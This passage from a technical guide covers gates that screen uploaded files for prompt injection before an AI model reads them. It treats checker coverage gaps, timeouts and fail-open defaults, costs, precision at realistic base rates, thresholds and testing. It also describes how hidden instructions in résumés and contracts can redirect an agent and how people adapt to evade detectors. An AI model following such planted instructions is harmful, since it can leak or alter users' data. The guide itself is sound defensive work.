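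When tracing is on, AWS reports how many characters the guardrail checked and how many there were in total. In Amazon's example the figures are 39 and 72, because the developer marked only the user's request for checking and left out a 33-character instruction. A difference between the two numbers is a useful warning that some text was not checked. Equal numbers are less informative, because AWS's *GuardrailTextCharactersCoverage* does not explain whether the total includes text inside an attached file. The operator should compare the number of characters checked with the length of the text its own extractor produced.

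A direct test is more reliable. The operator can set the guardrail to block a rare, harmless word, put that word in a PDF and attach the PDF to an ordinary question. If the model answers, the word filter did not check the file. The operator needs to repeat the test for the other filters, using material each one is meant to catch, because AWS describes a case in which a word filter checks text that another part of the guardrail skips.

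### Handling an unchecked file

For most document gates, the best default is to hold back the file and let the conversation continue. The manager can still ask general questions, so she loses less than if an error ended the session. She should be told that the system could not check the file, because calling it unsafe would accuse her supplier without evidence.

The application can check many of these files with a little more work. If a PDF is too large, it can extract the text and submit it in chunks. If a file is sent by reference, it can download the file, check it and give the model that same copy, because the content at a web address may change later. If a contract is password-protected, it can ask the manager for an unlocked version. After an outage, it can run the check again and tell her when the file is ready.

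Failing open is easier to justify when the operator's own staff wrote the files and the assistant can only produce text. Even then, the application should label the file as unchecked, keep it away from any tool that can send or change data, and check it once the checking service is working again. It should also report the share of files admitted this way, because a gate can have a perfect record on the files it checks and still let 6% of long contracts through unchecked.

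## Delay and cost

If a gate has to check all 64 chunks of the 200-page supply contract before the model starts on the manager's question, she waits for all the results and the operator pays for 64 checks. Checking several chunks at once shortens the wait but costs the same.

### Adding up the wait

The delay before the model can start has five parts:

total delay = extraction + OCR + queueing + classification + hand-over

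Every file needs extraction, but only scans and page comparisons need OCR. Queueing is the time that chunks spend waiting for a free classifier or for room in a request quota. Hand-over means storing the verdict and putting together the model's input, which should take very little time. For n chunks that take time t each, classification takes:

- one chunk after another: n × t
- k chunks at once: (n ÷ k, rounded up) × t

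At an assumed 100 milliseconds per chunk, the gate takes 6.4 seconds to check the 64 chunks one at a time. If it checks 16 at once, it needs four rounds, or 0.4 seconds.

OCR on a scanned document can take far longer than classification. Liu and Ming needed more than 20 seconds to turn one research paper into images and run OCR on it, so a 200-page scan could take minutes. The gate can process several pages at once and classify each chunk as soon as its pages are ready, so most of the classification happens while OCR is still running.

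The formula assumes that every call takes the same time, but a gate that checks many chunks at once has to wait for the slowest. One detector in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) had a median time of 41 ms, yet 1% of requests took longer than about 326 ms. If slow calls occur independently, 47% of 64-chunk files will have at least one call that slow. An operator should therefore ask a vendor for both the median and the P99, the time within which 99% of calls finish.

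### How long one call takes

Published times for safety checks vary widely. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that Uber runs on messages to and from its customer-facing AI agents. The other figures in the table come from *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) and *Semalith v1.4* (2026).

| Classifier | Hardware | Input | Time per call | Source |
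|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, a simple statistical model | 32-core server, no graphics card | Single prompts | 3.4 ms | *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* |
| Semalith, 184 million parameters | RTX 4090 | Up to 256 tokens | 11.6 ms | *Semalith v1.4* |
| DeBERTa, a small language model | V100 | Single prompts | 19 ms | *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* |
| Uber's guardrail, 30 billion parameters | One accelerator | Up to 4,096 tokens, mostly cached | 19–25 ms | Pal and colleagues |
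| Gemma-2B, 2 billion parameters | A100 | Single prompts | 48.5 ms | *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* |
| Llama Guard 2 | V100 | Single prompts | 141 ms | *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | RTX 4090 | Up to 256 tokens | 387 ms | *Semalith v1.4* |

A chunk of 10,000 characters is about 2,500 tokens, probably much longer than most prompts in these tests. Semalith cuts off its input at 256 tokens, so the contract would need at least 586 calls. At 11.6 ms each, they would take 6.8 seconds if run one after another, slightly longer than the 6.4 seconds for 64 calls at the assumed 100 ms.

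Uber's figure is also hard to apply to documents. About 93% of the tokens in its requests are the same instructions every time, and the server keeps the processed form of these in memory. A chunk of a contract would take longer because its text is new. The same model had a median latency of 95 ms when Uber compared candidate models.

Published times vary even for the same classifier. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) gives 50 to 90 ms for a group of classifiers that includes Llama Guard 3, measured on an older card than the one used for the 387 ms figure. One team may have timed a single pass through the model, while the other timed a complete written answer. Operators need to time their own chunks on their own hardware.

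Calling a remote service adds network delay. Pal and colleagues found that models behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs could not reliably answer within 100 ms, and chose a model that Uber could run itself. Those were general models, and a hosted classifier might be faster, but 100 ms is probably not too high an estimate for a remote call. A large model used as a judge is slower still. GPT-4o took nearly eight seconds per text in Li and Liu's test, and at that rate checking 64 chunks one after another would take about eight minutes.

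Some papers report the average time per prompt when a card processes many prompts together. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) gives 7.4 ms for Llama Guard 4, with all test prompts submitted in one batch. Such figures help an operator estimate how many cards to buy, but they don't show how long one user will wait.

### Checking every chunk in turn

API7's AISIX gateway sends Microsoft's detector at most 10,000 characters per call and waits for each result before making the next call. According to API7, the gateway has no limit on the number of chunks and no overall deadline. The 600,000-character contract needs 60 calls, which would take six seconds at 100 ms each.

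The gateway has a timeout for each call, which API7 sets to three seconds in its example. If Microsoft's service slowed to 2.9 seconds per call, no call would time out, and the manager would wait almost three minutes. Microsoft's harm classifier needs another 60 calls, so the wait could double if the gateway runs the two checks one after the other.

Because AISIX rechecks earlier messages by default, the manager may face the same wait again with her second question and her third.

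LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail* describes stopping at the first flag, as TrueFoundry does, but a harmless file that raises no false alarm still needs every call. Checking 16 chunks at once and stopping after any round that raises a flag still avoids most of the unnecessary calls, with a much shorter wait.

### Shortening the wait

The simplest improvement is to start the check when the file arrives. If the manager takes 20 seconds to type her question, a 6.4-second check will finish before she sends it. The injection detector works just as well this early, but the verdict on harmful content still has to wait for her question. The operator also pays to check files that nobody asks about. Early checking doesn't help when the assistant fetches a contract from a shared drive in the middle of an answer.

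Reusing verdicts removes the wait for text that the gate has already checked. Google Cloud suggests storing Model Armor's results for identical prompts, especially common or less sensitive ones, but warns developers to consider security and whether the results are still current. Turbo360's *AI Content Safety*, a guide to Azure costs, also recommends reusing results for nearly identical content. Doing so would be dangerous in a document gate, because two copies of a contract may differ only by one hidden sentence.

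With exact hashes, the main drawback is that a stored verdict can remain in use after the classifier that produced it has changed. The gate's record of the classifier version won't show the change if a vendor updates a hosted model without renaming it, so stored verdicts should expire. An operator that serves several firms should also store each firm's verdicts separately, because an unusually fast check could otherwise reveal that another firm had uploaded the same document.

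Storing results by chunk as well as by file lets the gate reuse earlier results when a contract is revised. But if the gate cuts the text every 9,500 characters, one added word shifts every later chunk and changes its hash. Cutting at clause headings would leave most chunks unchanged, so the gate would recheck only the revised clauses.

A staged check runs a cheap classifier on everything and a stronger one on doubtful cases. The idea is older than language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to object-detection software from 2001, whose cheap first step discarded most of the irrelevant material. If the cheap classifier costs a per chunk, the strong one costs b, and a share f of chunks needs both:

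average cost per chunk = a + f × b

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of such a system at Anthropic, designed to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first classifier cost about a third as much as the second, stronger one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. By the formula, the two together cost 0.43 times as much as running the strong classifier on everything. The whole system cost 5.4 times less than Anthropic's previous single classifier, but much of the saving came from a newer version of the strong classifier, which alone cut the cost by a factor of three.

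Staging saves less time on long documents than these figures suggest. If the first classifier sends 10% of harmless chunks to the judge, and does so independently for each chunk, 99.9% of harmless 64-chunk files will have at least one chunk sent on and will have to wait for both stages. If each stage processes 16 chunks at once, and a batch takes the first classifier 100 ms and the judge two seconds, the wait is usually about 2.4 seconds. Sending all 64 chunks to the judge would take eight seconds.

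To limit what the lightweight first classifier misses, Cunningham and colleagues set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their known attacks. They could do this because a flag led to a second check, not a refusal. Pal and colleagues also considered a staged design, with a fast search for similar examples followed by a language model. It classified messages well, but they chose the language model alone to avoid maintaining two systems for every agent.

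The fourth option is to start the chat model and the check together and hold back the answer until the check finishes. The manager waits for the slower of the two. If the check takes 6.4 seconds and the model takes 10, she gets her answer after 10 seconds instead of 16.4. The application can't show the answer word by word while the check is running, and it discards the answer if the check flags the contract.

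Checking a document while the model is already reading it is acceptable for an assistant that only writes text, as long as the operator doesn't mind paying for discarded answers. For an assistant with tools, the check can come too late, because the model may already have followed the document's instructions to send an email. OpenAI's library for building agents runs input checks in parallel with the model by default, and OpenAI warns that the model may already have used tokens or run tools when a check triggers. These checks also run only on the first agent in a workflow, so they don't cover a file that a second agent opens. OpenAI advises developers to make the model wait for the check when starting early would be too expensive or risky.

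An application can start the model before the safety check finishes and withhold the model's tools until the result arrives. It should withhold search tools too, because a web search can send text from the document to an outside server. For most document-screening systems, however, checking several chunks in parallel at upload shortens the wait enough without giving the model an unchecked file.

### What a check costs

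Microsoft bills by the text record, which holds up to 1,000 characters, according to its *Azure AI Content Safety pricing*. Longer inputs count as one record for each 1,000 characters, rounded up, so 7,500 characters count as eight records. The contract comes to 600 records without overlap. Splitting it into 64 chunks with an overlap of 500 characters raises the total to 632, because the 63 full chunks have ten records each and the last has two.

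Turbo360 gives the standard price as $0.38 per 1,000 records, and LiteLLM uses the same figure in its configuration example. At that rate, checking the contract costs about 24 cents with either the injection detector or the harm classifier, and about 48 cents with both. *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety* (Zarfati, 2023) gives the launch price as $0.75 per 1,000 records, about twice as much. Microsoft notes that the actual price depends on the customer's agreement, the purchase date and the exchange rate.

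Rounding up makes very small chunks expensive. A chunk of 1,001 characters counts as two records, so an operator who cuts the text just above a multiple of 1,000 can pay for almost twice as much text as the contract contains. Microsoft's free tier allows 5,000 records a month, enough to run one of the two checks on seven such contracts. When the records run out, the service stops, and the gate must treat any further files as unchecked.

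Amazon and Google charge less per contract. AWS cut its price for content filters to $0.15 per 1,000 text units in December 2024 (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%*, 2024). As of July 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* lists about €0.26 for its European cloud. Google Cloud's *Model Armor* lists $0.10 per million tokens above an allowance of 3 billion tokens a month. That allowance would cover about 20,000 contracts of this length.

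| Service | Price | One pass over the contract, without overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, one check | $0.38 per 1,000 records | $0.23 |
| Amazon, content filters | $0.15 per 1,000 text units | $0.09, assuming 1,000 characters per unit |
| Amazon's European cloud, content filters | €0.26 per 1,000 text units | €0.16, on the same assumption |
| Google, above the allowance | $0.10 per million tokens | $0.015 |

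These costs are small unless a system repeats the checks. An office that uploads 1,000 such contracts a month would pay Microsoft about $480 for both checks. If users asked ten questions about each contract and the gateway rechecked the whole document each time, the office would pay about $4,800. Reusing the verdicts from the first question would save most of that money.

Running a classifier on one's own hardware can cost much less per call. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* estimates $0.17 per million requests for its support vector machine and $13.54 for Gemma-2B. At the Gemma-2B rate, 64 calls would cost less than a tenth of a cent, although long chunks would cost more and hardware costs money even when idle. The support vector machine was almost as accurate, with an F1 of about 0.96 against 0.97, but the test data resembled the training data. The difference might be larger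 on real contracts.

### The overhead of deployed classifiers

AI companies usually report this cost as a share of the chat model's computing power. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, described in 2025, added 23.7% to compute costs and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the second generation adds roughly 1% to compute costs when applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. Over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

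Most of the saving came from using a probe as the first stage. A probe is a small classifier that reads the chat model's internal calculations, so it doesn't have to process the text again. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reports that a probe added 4 ms when it shared the chat model's pass through the text and 26 ms when it ran separately. Cunningham and colleagues report that adding probes made their staged system eight times cheaper.

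Few operators of document gates can expect an overhead as low as 1%. A probe needs access to the chat model's internals, which only the provider or someone running an open model has. It can stop an answer, but it can't keep the file from the model because it works only once the model has begun reading. The percentage also depends on the chat model, since the same separate classifier would add a much larger share to the cost of running a small, cheap model. Anthropic's system was built to find requests for help with weapons, so its figures are weak evidence about detecting hidden instructions in contracts.

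Other companies have published less about costs. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, reports that Google DeepMind uses probes on Gemini to catch misuse for cyberattacks. It also reports that OpenAI monitors all tool use by its Astra model for signs of misalignment, which OpenAI says takes significant computing power. Uber's guardrail met its target of answering 90% of calls within 100 ms at every load tested, from 5 to 50 requests a second. But P99 latency rose from 77 to 104 ms over that range, so heavier load would noticeably delay a long file with many chunks before it delayed a single message.

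### Quotas and deadlines

A quota limits how much time checking chunks in parallel can save. Model Armor's default quota of 1,200 calls a minute is enough for 400 contracts if each needs three calls, but only 18 if each is split into 64 small chunks. If the gate checks 16 chunks at once and each check takes 100 ms, it makes 160 calls a second and uses up the minute's quota in 7.5 seconds.

If a team then uploads a folder of 50 contracts, the gate must make 3,200 calls, and the last contracts wait more than two minutes no matter how many calls it can run at once. Google Cloud also lists a lower quota of 600 requests a minute for some integrations between Model Armor and other Google Cloud services.

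Google Cloud advises developers to request a higher quota, queue work that nobody is waiting for, and wait longer before each retry. It also recommends turning off unneeded filters and running the application and the check in the same region. A document gate should check a file whose owner has already asked a question before it checks a folder uploaded for later.

An overall deadline prevents waits of several minutes, but the operator has to decide what to do with any unchecked chunks. With a two-second deadline and 100 ms per chunk, a serial check covers only 20 of the 64 chunks. The application can wait longer or, as with any other incompletely checked file, hold the contract back, pass on only the checked part, or let it all through. In each case, the gate should let the remaining calls finish and store their results for the manager's later questions.

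Uber's guardrail avoids long waits by rejecting inputs over 4,096 tokens before using the accelerator, which affects 2.1% of production traffic. The limit may suit short messages to a travel or delivery service, but it would exclude most contracts.

A timeout that cuts off few calls can also affect many files. With the call times in *Reflex-Guard*, a timeout of 326 ms would cut off only 1% of calls but leave 47% of 64-chunk files with at least one missing result. One retry would reduce that to about 0.6% of files, if slow calls are independent, and would add at most 326 ms per file when all its chunks run at once.

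If a check returns no result, the software's default setting determines whether the file is blocked. OpenAI's separate Guardrails library treats a check that fails to run as one that found nothing, unless the developer turns on a strict mode that raises an error. Even a mistyped model name can cause this failure, so an unusually fast result may mean the check didn't run.

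## Measuring errors and setting the threshold

A gate that finishes every check can still miss bad files and stop harmless ones. Published tests measure how often this happens, but their test sets usually contain a far higher share of bad files than an office receives, so an operator has to convert the figures before using them to choose a detector or a threshold.

### From test counts to real uploads

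Thienpreecha and Subramanian tested their hybrid detector on 2,919 of the generated one-page PDFs in CrackedPDFs, with these results:

| Test files | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 973 injected | 971 | 2 |
| 1,946 harmless | 78 | 1,868 |

The detector's recall was 99.8%, its false alarm rate was 4.0%, and 93% of its flags were right. The 93% applies only when a third of the files are injected, as they were in this test. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the formula for other base rates. With base rate b, recall r and false alarm rate f:

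precision = b × r ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

If 1% of 10,000 uploads contained an injection, the detector would correctly flag about 100 files and wrongly flag 4.0% of the other 9,900, or about 400, so only about one flag in five would be correct.

| Share of 10,000 uploads injected | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third, as in the test | 3,326 | 267 | 93% |
| 10% | 998 | 361 | 73% |
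| 1% | 100 | 397 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 400 | 2.4% |

At a base rate of 1%, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1% for half the flags to be right, and to about 0.1% for nine in ten to be right. Shire and Kim likewise calculated that their best detector's precision falls from 89% when one text in ten contains an injection to 7% when one in a thousand does.

Vendors often quote AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random harmless one. AUROC doesn't depend on how common bad cases are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still have low precision. Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors that search records of an agent's tool use for signs of hijacking. One had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore treats ranking texts by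 risk and deciding whether to allow or block them as separate tasks. A buyer should ask for recall at a fixed low false alarm rate, such as 1%.

Precision also depends on which harmless files people upload. In the test by Abbasi and colleagues, changing only the share of difficult harmless cases made precision vary between 3.9% and 11.7%. A security team that uploads training handouts will therefore get less reliable flags than an accounts department that uploads invoices, even with the same detector and the same number of injections.

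The 4.0% rate may not hold for real files. Because of sampling error, the true rate could be 3% or 5%, but that range applies only to generated pages of the same kind. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), ProtectAI's second detector flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30% and 67% of harmless tool outputs (the records and messages that software returns to an agent) in two simulated settings. Another detector gave its highest score to a message confirming a password update. Real contracts differ from one-page synthetic PDFs at least as much as emails differ from tool outputs.

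### How common injections are

The reported figure of roughly 1% comes from Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a hiring platform, in two collections covering July 2019 to December 2025. In their main detector, a program first looks for text that a reader could hardly see, such as tiny letters or letters close to the background colour. A language model, GPT-5, then reads only those excerpts and classifies each as an attempt to manipulate the screening or an accident, such as a leftover watermark.

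The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, 1.19% of one collection and 0.91% of the other. To check these results, the researchers used a second method on 62,029 of the résumés. They gave a model the page images and the extracted text and asked which of the text was missing from the page images. They then reviewed samples by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Reviewed by hand | Real injections |
|---|---|---|---|
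| Both methods | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Main detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Page comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

From these counts, Zhang and colleagues estimate the main detector's precision at 86%. They call their 1% figure a conservative lower bound because the detector must have missed some injections, but that figure also includes false alarms. If 86% of the 2,030 flags were right, about 1,750 of the flagged résumés contained injections, which lowers the 1% to 0.9%. The number missed is much less certain. Finding no injections in 100 unflagged résumés is compatible with a rate of 3%, which would mean about 1,800 more in that group alone.

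A bigger problem with the figure is that more than 90% of the injections the researchers counted contained no instructions. They were hidden lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Applicants were already hiding such text in 2019, probably to influence keyword searches. Based on the published percentages, about 140 résumés (0.07%) contained hidden instructions. At that base rate, fewer than one in 50 of the CrackedPDFs detector's flags would be correct.

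A recruiter may want to catch hidden skills too, since a model could treat them as real. But most injection detectors look for instructions. Zhang and colleagues tried three existing detectors on 10,000 of the résumés, 100 of them injected. Meta's PromptGuard caught 5 of the 100 and PromptArmor caught 7. DataSentinel caught 87 but also flagged nearly all the harmless résumés. The comparison favours the researchers' own two methods, because they chose the 100 from résumés that both of those methods had flagged. An operator should decide whether hidden keywords count as an injection before using another study's base rate or buying a detector.

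The base rate also changes over time. In the longer-running collection, the share of résumés flagged rose from 0.6–0.8% before 2024 to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% by late 2025. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), a Duke University article, reports a sevenfold rise in the number of flagged résumés between July 2024 and November 2025. The number could rise while the share fell because the platform was receiving many more résumés. The share of bad files affects precision, and their number affects how much work reviewers have.

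Other uploads may have very different rates. An applicant writes a résumé to influence a decision and can guess that software will read it first, whereas someone uploading her own lecture notes has no such motive. Murray's PhantomLint found no real injections in the conference papers it scanned. Rates can vary even among résumés. According to Search Engine Journal, a Stanford researcher hiring one laboratory technician found hidden text in several applications. A supplier also gains if its contract misleads the model, but nobody has published a rate for contracts. Until an operator has its own figures, it should do the calculation for both 0.1% and 1%.

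### What each error costs

The best threshold depends on what each error costs. If M is the average cost of a miss and A the average cost of a false alarm:

expected cost per file = b × (1 − r) × M + (1 − b) × f × A

Suppose the manager's firm receives 10,000 contracts, 1% of which contain an injection, and blocks every contract that the gate flags. The firm estimates that a miss costs €500 on average and a wrongly blocked contract €10 in staff time. The error rates in the table are invented for the example.

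| Threshold | Recall | False alarm rate | Missed | Wrongly blocked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 6% | 2 | 594 | €6,940 |
| Medium | 90% | 1% | 10 | 99 | €5,990 |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 30 | 10 | €15,100 |

The medium threshold costs the least. Moving from medium to low would catch 8 more injections but block 495 more harmless contracts, or about 62 false alarms for each extra catch. That would lower the total cost only if a miss cost more than 62 times as much as a false alarm, and here it costs 50 times as much. A firm that can't estimate the cost of either error can usually still say whether it would accept 62 unnecessary blocks to prevent one miss.

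These costs depend on what the application does after it flags a document. Suppose it shows the manager the suspicious passage and lets her choose whether to continue, so that a false alarm costs only €1 of her time. If users always reject a real injection, the low threshold would cost €1,594 and the medium one €5,099. If one in five continued anyway, the low threshold would cost about €11,400, more than blocking at the medium threshold. Removing the passage avoids that risk but makes a false alarm more costly.

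A miss costs more if the assistant can send emails or make payments. At €5,000 per miss, blocking at the low threshold would cost €15,940, compared with €50,990 at the medium one. An operator that uses the same classifier for a simple summariser and an agent should therefore set a different threshold for each.

The average cost of a miss also depends on how often the chat model follows an injection. *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports about 40,000 grading trials, in which simple injections had negligible effects on most leading models. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception, as wordy injections affected it when placed at the beginning or middle of longer papers. The older, smaller GPT-4o mini was highly susceptible. In the University of Turin's peer-review test, by contrast, some kinds of instruction almost always worked. The two tests used different tasks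 and wording, so neither gives a rate for contract summaries, which an operator should measure on its own system. If the model follows one injection in ten and each success costs €5,000, a miss costs €500 on average.

If a detector's score were a true probability, the best threshold would follow directly from the costs. The gate should flag a file when:

probability that the file is bad > A ÷ (A + M)

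With the original costs, the threshold is 10 ÷ 510, or about 2%. The common default of 50% would be right only if a miss and a false alarm cost the same.

However, scores are rarely true probabilities. Shire and Kim found that both of their language-model detectors were overconfident. A standard correction roughly halved the gap between scores and actual frequencies but left the false alarm rate at the 0.5 threshold unchanged, because it never moves a score across 0.5. It is safer to try several thresholds on labelled files, count both kinds of error at each one, and put the results into the cost formula.

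### Google's three confidence levels

Google Cloud's Model Armor lets operators choose from three levels instead of setting a numerical threshold. The names can be confusing because "High" is the least strict level, where the filter reports a match only when it is highly confident.

| Level | False alarm risk, according to Google | Google's advice |
|---|---|---|
| High | Very low | For live services that should interrupt users as little as possible |
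| Medium and above | Moderate | For standard business applications |
| Low and above | High | Use with caution, perhaps for injections where a miss would be serious |

Google recommends starting with High for hate speech and harassment. For injections, it recommends Medium, or High for applications such as Gemini Enterprise. It advises against Low for general harm categories because it would block too much harmless content. Google suggests moving to High if false alarms remain common, and cautiously lowering the level for a single category if too much harmful content gets through in that category.

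This is reasonable advice for a service that blocks whatever it flags. It is less suitable for an application that shows the user the flagged passage and lets her decide, because false alarms then do less harm and a stricter level may be worthwhile. Google gives no error rates for the levels, so an operator can't tell from the documentation how many more files Medium would flag than High.

An operator can measure this by sending the same labelled files through three templates, Google's name for saved sets of filter settings. Google recommends separate templates for prompts and answers. Uploaded documents should have their own too, because a filter level that works for one-line questions may flag too many long contracts.

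### Building the test

The harmless test files should resemble the real uploads in file type, language, length and subject. The operator should count errors per file, not per chunk. The test set also has to be large enough to confirm the target false-positive rate. If a gate flags none of 300 harmless files, the operator can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. Confirming a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 files with no flags.

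Difficult harmless files, such as machine manuals, court judgments and handouts that quote prompt injections, belong in a separate group with their own false alarm rate. The operator can then weight that rate by the group's actual share of uploads. If these files make up 5% of uploads and the gate flags 30% of them, they add 1.5 percentage points to the overall false alarm rate.

A test should report the detection rate for each class of bad file separately, because an average can hide a class that the detector nearly always misses. Liu compared detectors on BIPIA, a public test set of injections placed in emails, tables and answers about code. One class consists of instructions to do a harmless but unrelated task. With thresholds set for a 1% false alarm rate, PIGuard caught 93% of that class, the next best detector caught 39%, and none of the others caught more than 20%. Results for small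 classes are also uncertain. A detector that catches all 20 test files in a class could still miss up to 14% of such files in use.

The injections should appear inside realistic documents. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests detectors separately on direct orders and on instructions embedded in a host document. Zhang and colleagues suspect that existing detectors did badly partly because a résumé's long, ordinary text overwhelmed the short injection. An operator can insert the wording from published test sets into its own sample contracts.

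The test set needs both harmless and bad files in each language that users upload, preferably written by fluent speakers. Shire and Kim tested only English, so their rates don't apply to a Hungarian lease. Testing files in other languages can also reveal a forgotten setting, because operators have to enable multi-language detection in Model Armor.

### Holding out whole classes

Developers usually divide examples at random between training and testing. The test files then closely resemble the training files, so the detector's test score is a poor guide to its performance on other kinds of attack. For example, with a 1% false alarm rate, PIGuard caught 95% of the BIPIA injections but only 2% of those in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents that handle emails, bookings and payments. Liu found that PIGuard gave every text the same score as InjecGuard, the detector that Li and Liu built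 to reduce false alarms.

PIGuard's published training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA. Liu removed every attack text that BIPIA reserves for training, but this lowered PIGuard's recall only from 98% to 95%. The remaining attacks came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of emails and tables.

Another comparison suggests that the surrounding text matters more than the wording of the attack. PIGuard had trained on 53 of 62 attack instructions from a third collection, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 in product records, PIGuard caught 52% of the outputs containing attacks it had trained on and 56% of those containing the other nine. The Horizon-Labs detector, which did best on both agent tests, had trained on injections inside documents and tool responses. Liu found no copies of the test attacks in the parts of its training data that he checked.

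An operator who trains a detector or tunes a threshold should hold out at least one whole class of injection and one source of documents for testing. Repeating this with a different class each time gives a range of results for unfamiliar attacks. A buyer who can't retrain the detector should ask what data the vendor used, and test on documents the vendor has never had.

### Tracing a harmless marker

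Classifier tests don't show whether the classifier receives the whole file. To check this, the operator can put a different harmless nonsense word in each part of a test file as a marker, then record which markers appear in the text sent to the classifier and which appear in the input sent to the model. A Word file needs markers in the body, header, footnotes, tables, comments, metadata and an image. A presentation also needs one in the speaker notes, and a spreadsheet needs one in each sheet. Long files need markers near the beginning, middle and end. The operator repeats the test for every accepted file type and upload method.

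| Checker received the word | Model received it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing, for this part of the file |
| Yes | No | Decide whether users need this part |
| No | Yes | Close the gap before relying on the gate |
| No | No | Tell users that the system ignores this part |

If the provider extracts the text, the operator may not be able to inspect the model's full input. The operator can instead put an unusual word in a test file as a marker and ask the model to list any unusual words in the file. If the model lists the marker, it must have received it, as long as the word appeared nowhere else. Models can overlook words, so an answer that omits the marker proves little.

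Thienpreecha and Subramanian validated their test files in a similar way. They used at least two extraction methods, and they used OCR to check that the marker was hidden on the displayed page. An operator also needs several extraction methods if the firm's products process files in different ways.

The final test should run files through the complete gate and count clear, flagged and incomplete results separately. If the gate holds back a contract containing an injection only because the file is too large, the detector hasn't caught the injection. Counting it as caught would overstate recall, and the file would go through if someone later changed the gate to fail open.

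### Log-only running, appeals and updates

After the test, the operator should run the gate for a few weeks without blocking anything. The logs will show how often it flags real uploads, and reviewers can check how many of those flags are correct. The gate offers no protection during this trial, so if the assistant can send or change data, the operator should restrict those functions until the trial ends.

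Finding missed injections is much harder. If 1% of uploads are injected and the gate catches 90% of those, only about one in 1,000 unflagged files is a miss, so a random sample of 100 will usually contain none. Reviewers will find more by reading files that scored just below the threshold, or files that a different detector flagged.

A second detector also allows a rough estimate of what both missed:

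estimated total = found by the first × found by the second ÷ found by both

Based on the manual reviews in the résumé study, the main detector found about 683 real injections and the page comparison found 558, including 517 that both found. The formula gives a total of about 737. At least one method found 724 of these, which suggests that both missed about 13. The estimate assumes that the two methods' misses are unrelated, but both looked for hidden text and could easily miss the same files, so the true total may be higher.

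Once blocking begins, users need a way to appeal. Google Cloud recommends collecting reports of wrongly blocked content and using them to adjust the filters. Appeals reveal false alarms that the test files didn't cover, but some users give up or take the file to another tool instead of appealing. There are therefore at least as many false alarms as successful appeals. Someone who wants a harmful file to get through can appeal too, so a reviewer should check the file before the operator releases it or adds it to the harmless test set.

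A flag doesn't prove that the uploader did anything wrong. According to Kingery, some applicants in the résumé study may have unknowingly used templates that contained hidden text. The message to the user should describe the flagged passage without accusing anyone of cheating.

Operators should repeat the tests whenever the classifier, extractor, chat model or settings change, because the old threshold may not suit the new version. Shire and Kim trained the same detector five times with different random starting values, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although accuracy at those thresholds hardly changed. An operator who kept the old threshold after retraining could get far more misses or false alarms without any warning.

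After an update, it helps to compare the old and new verdicts file by file. Both versions may flag 2% of harmless files, but if the new one flags mostly leases, the department that handles leases will have trouble uploading them. A vendor may also update a hosted classifier without announcing it, so a small fixed set of files should go through the gate every week.

### People who adapt to the gate

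A fixed test set counts each file once, but a person whose file is blocked can change it and try again, and needs only one success. Ten independent attempts against a gate with 95% recall would have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting at least one file through. Someone who learned from each refusal would probably do better. Liu therefore treats recall on fixed tests as an upper limit on recall against people who adapt to a particular detector.

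Fixed tests are still useful because many real attempts are simple, and a gate that misses simple injections in a fixed test will also miss them in use. Every instruction that Zhang and colleagues found in the résumés was in ordinary readable language, and none showed signs of having been optimised by software against a particular model.

Developers can also fit a gate too closely to its test files. If they change the threshold after every run on the same files, the results will improve on those files but perhaps not on others. The operator should keep a second set of files that the developers never see, use it only before major releases, and regularly add bad files found in live use. It should also watch for accounts that upload many slightly different versions of a flagged file, since a test that counts each file separately can't measure that behaviour.

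## Protection when the check misses something

Even a well-tested check will let some bad files reach the model. The damage then depends on how the model treats the text and what actions the assistant can take.

### The argument that no gate can catch everything

Some researchers argue that better engineering will never remove these misses completely. Their argument has three premises:

1. The checker is usually weaker than the model it protects.
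2. The meaning of a text depends on context that the checker may not have.
3. People can express the same request in an unlimited number of ways.

If all three hold, there will always be some text that the gate passes and the model still understands and follows.

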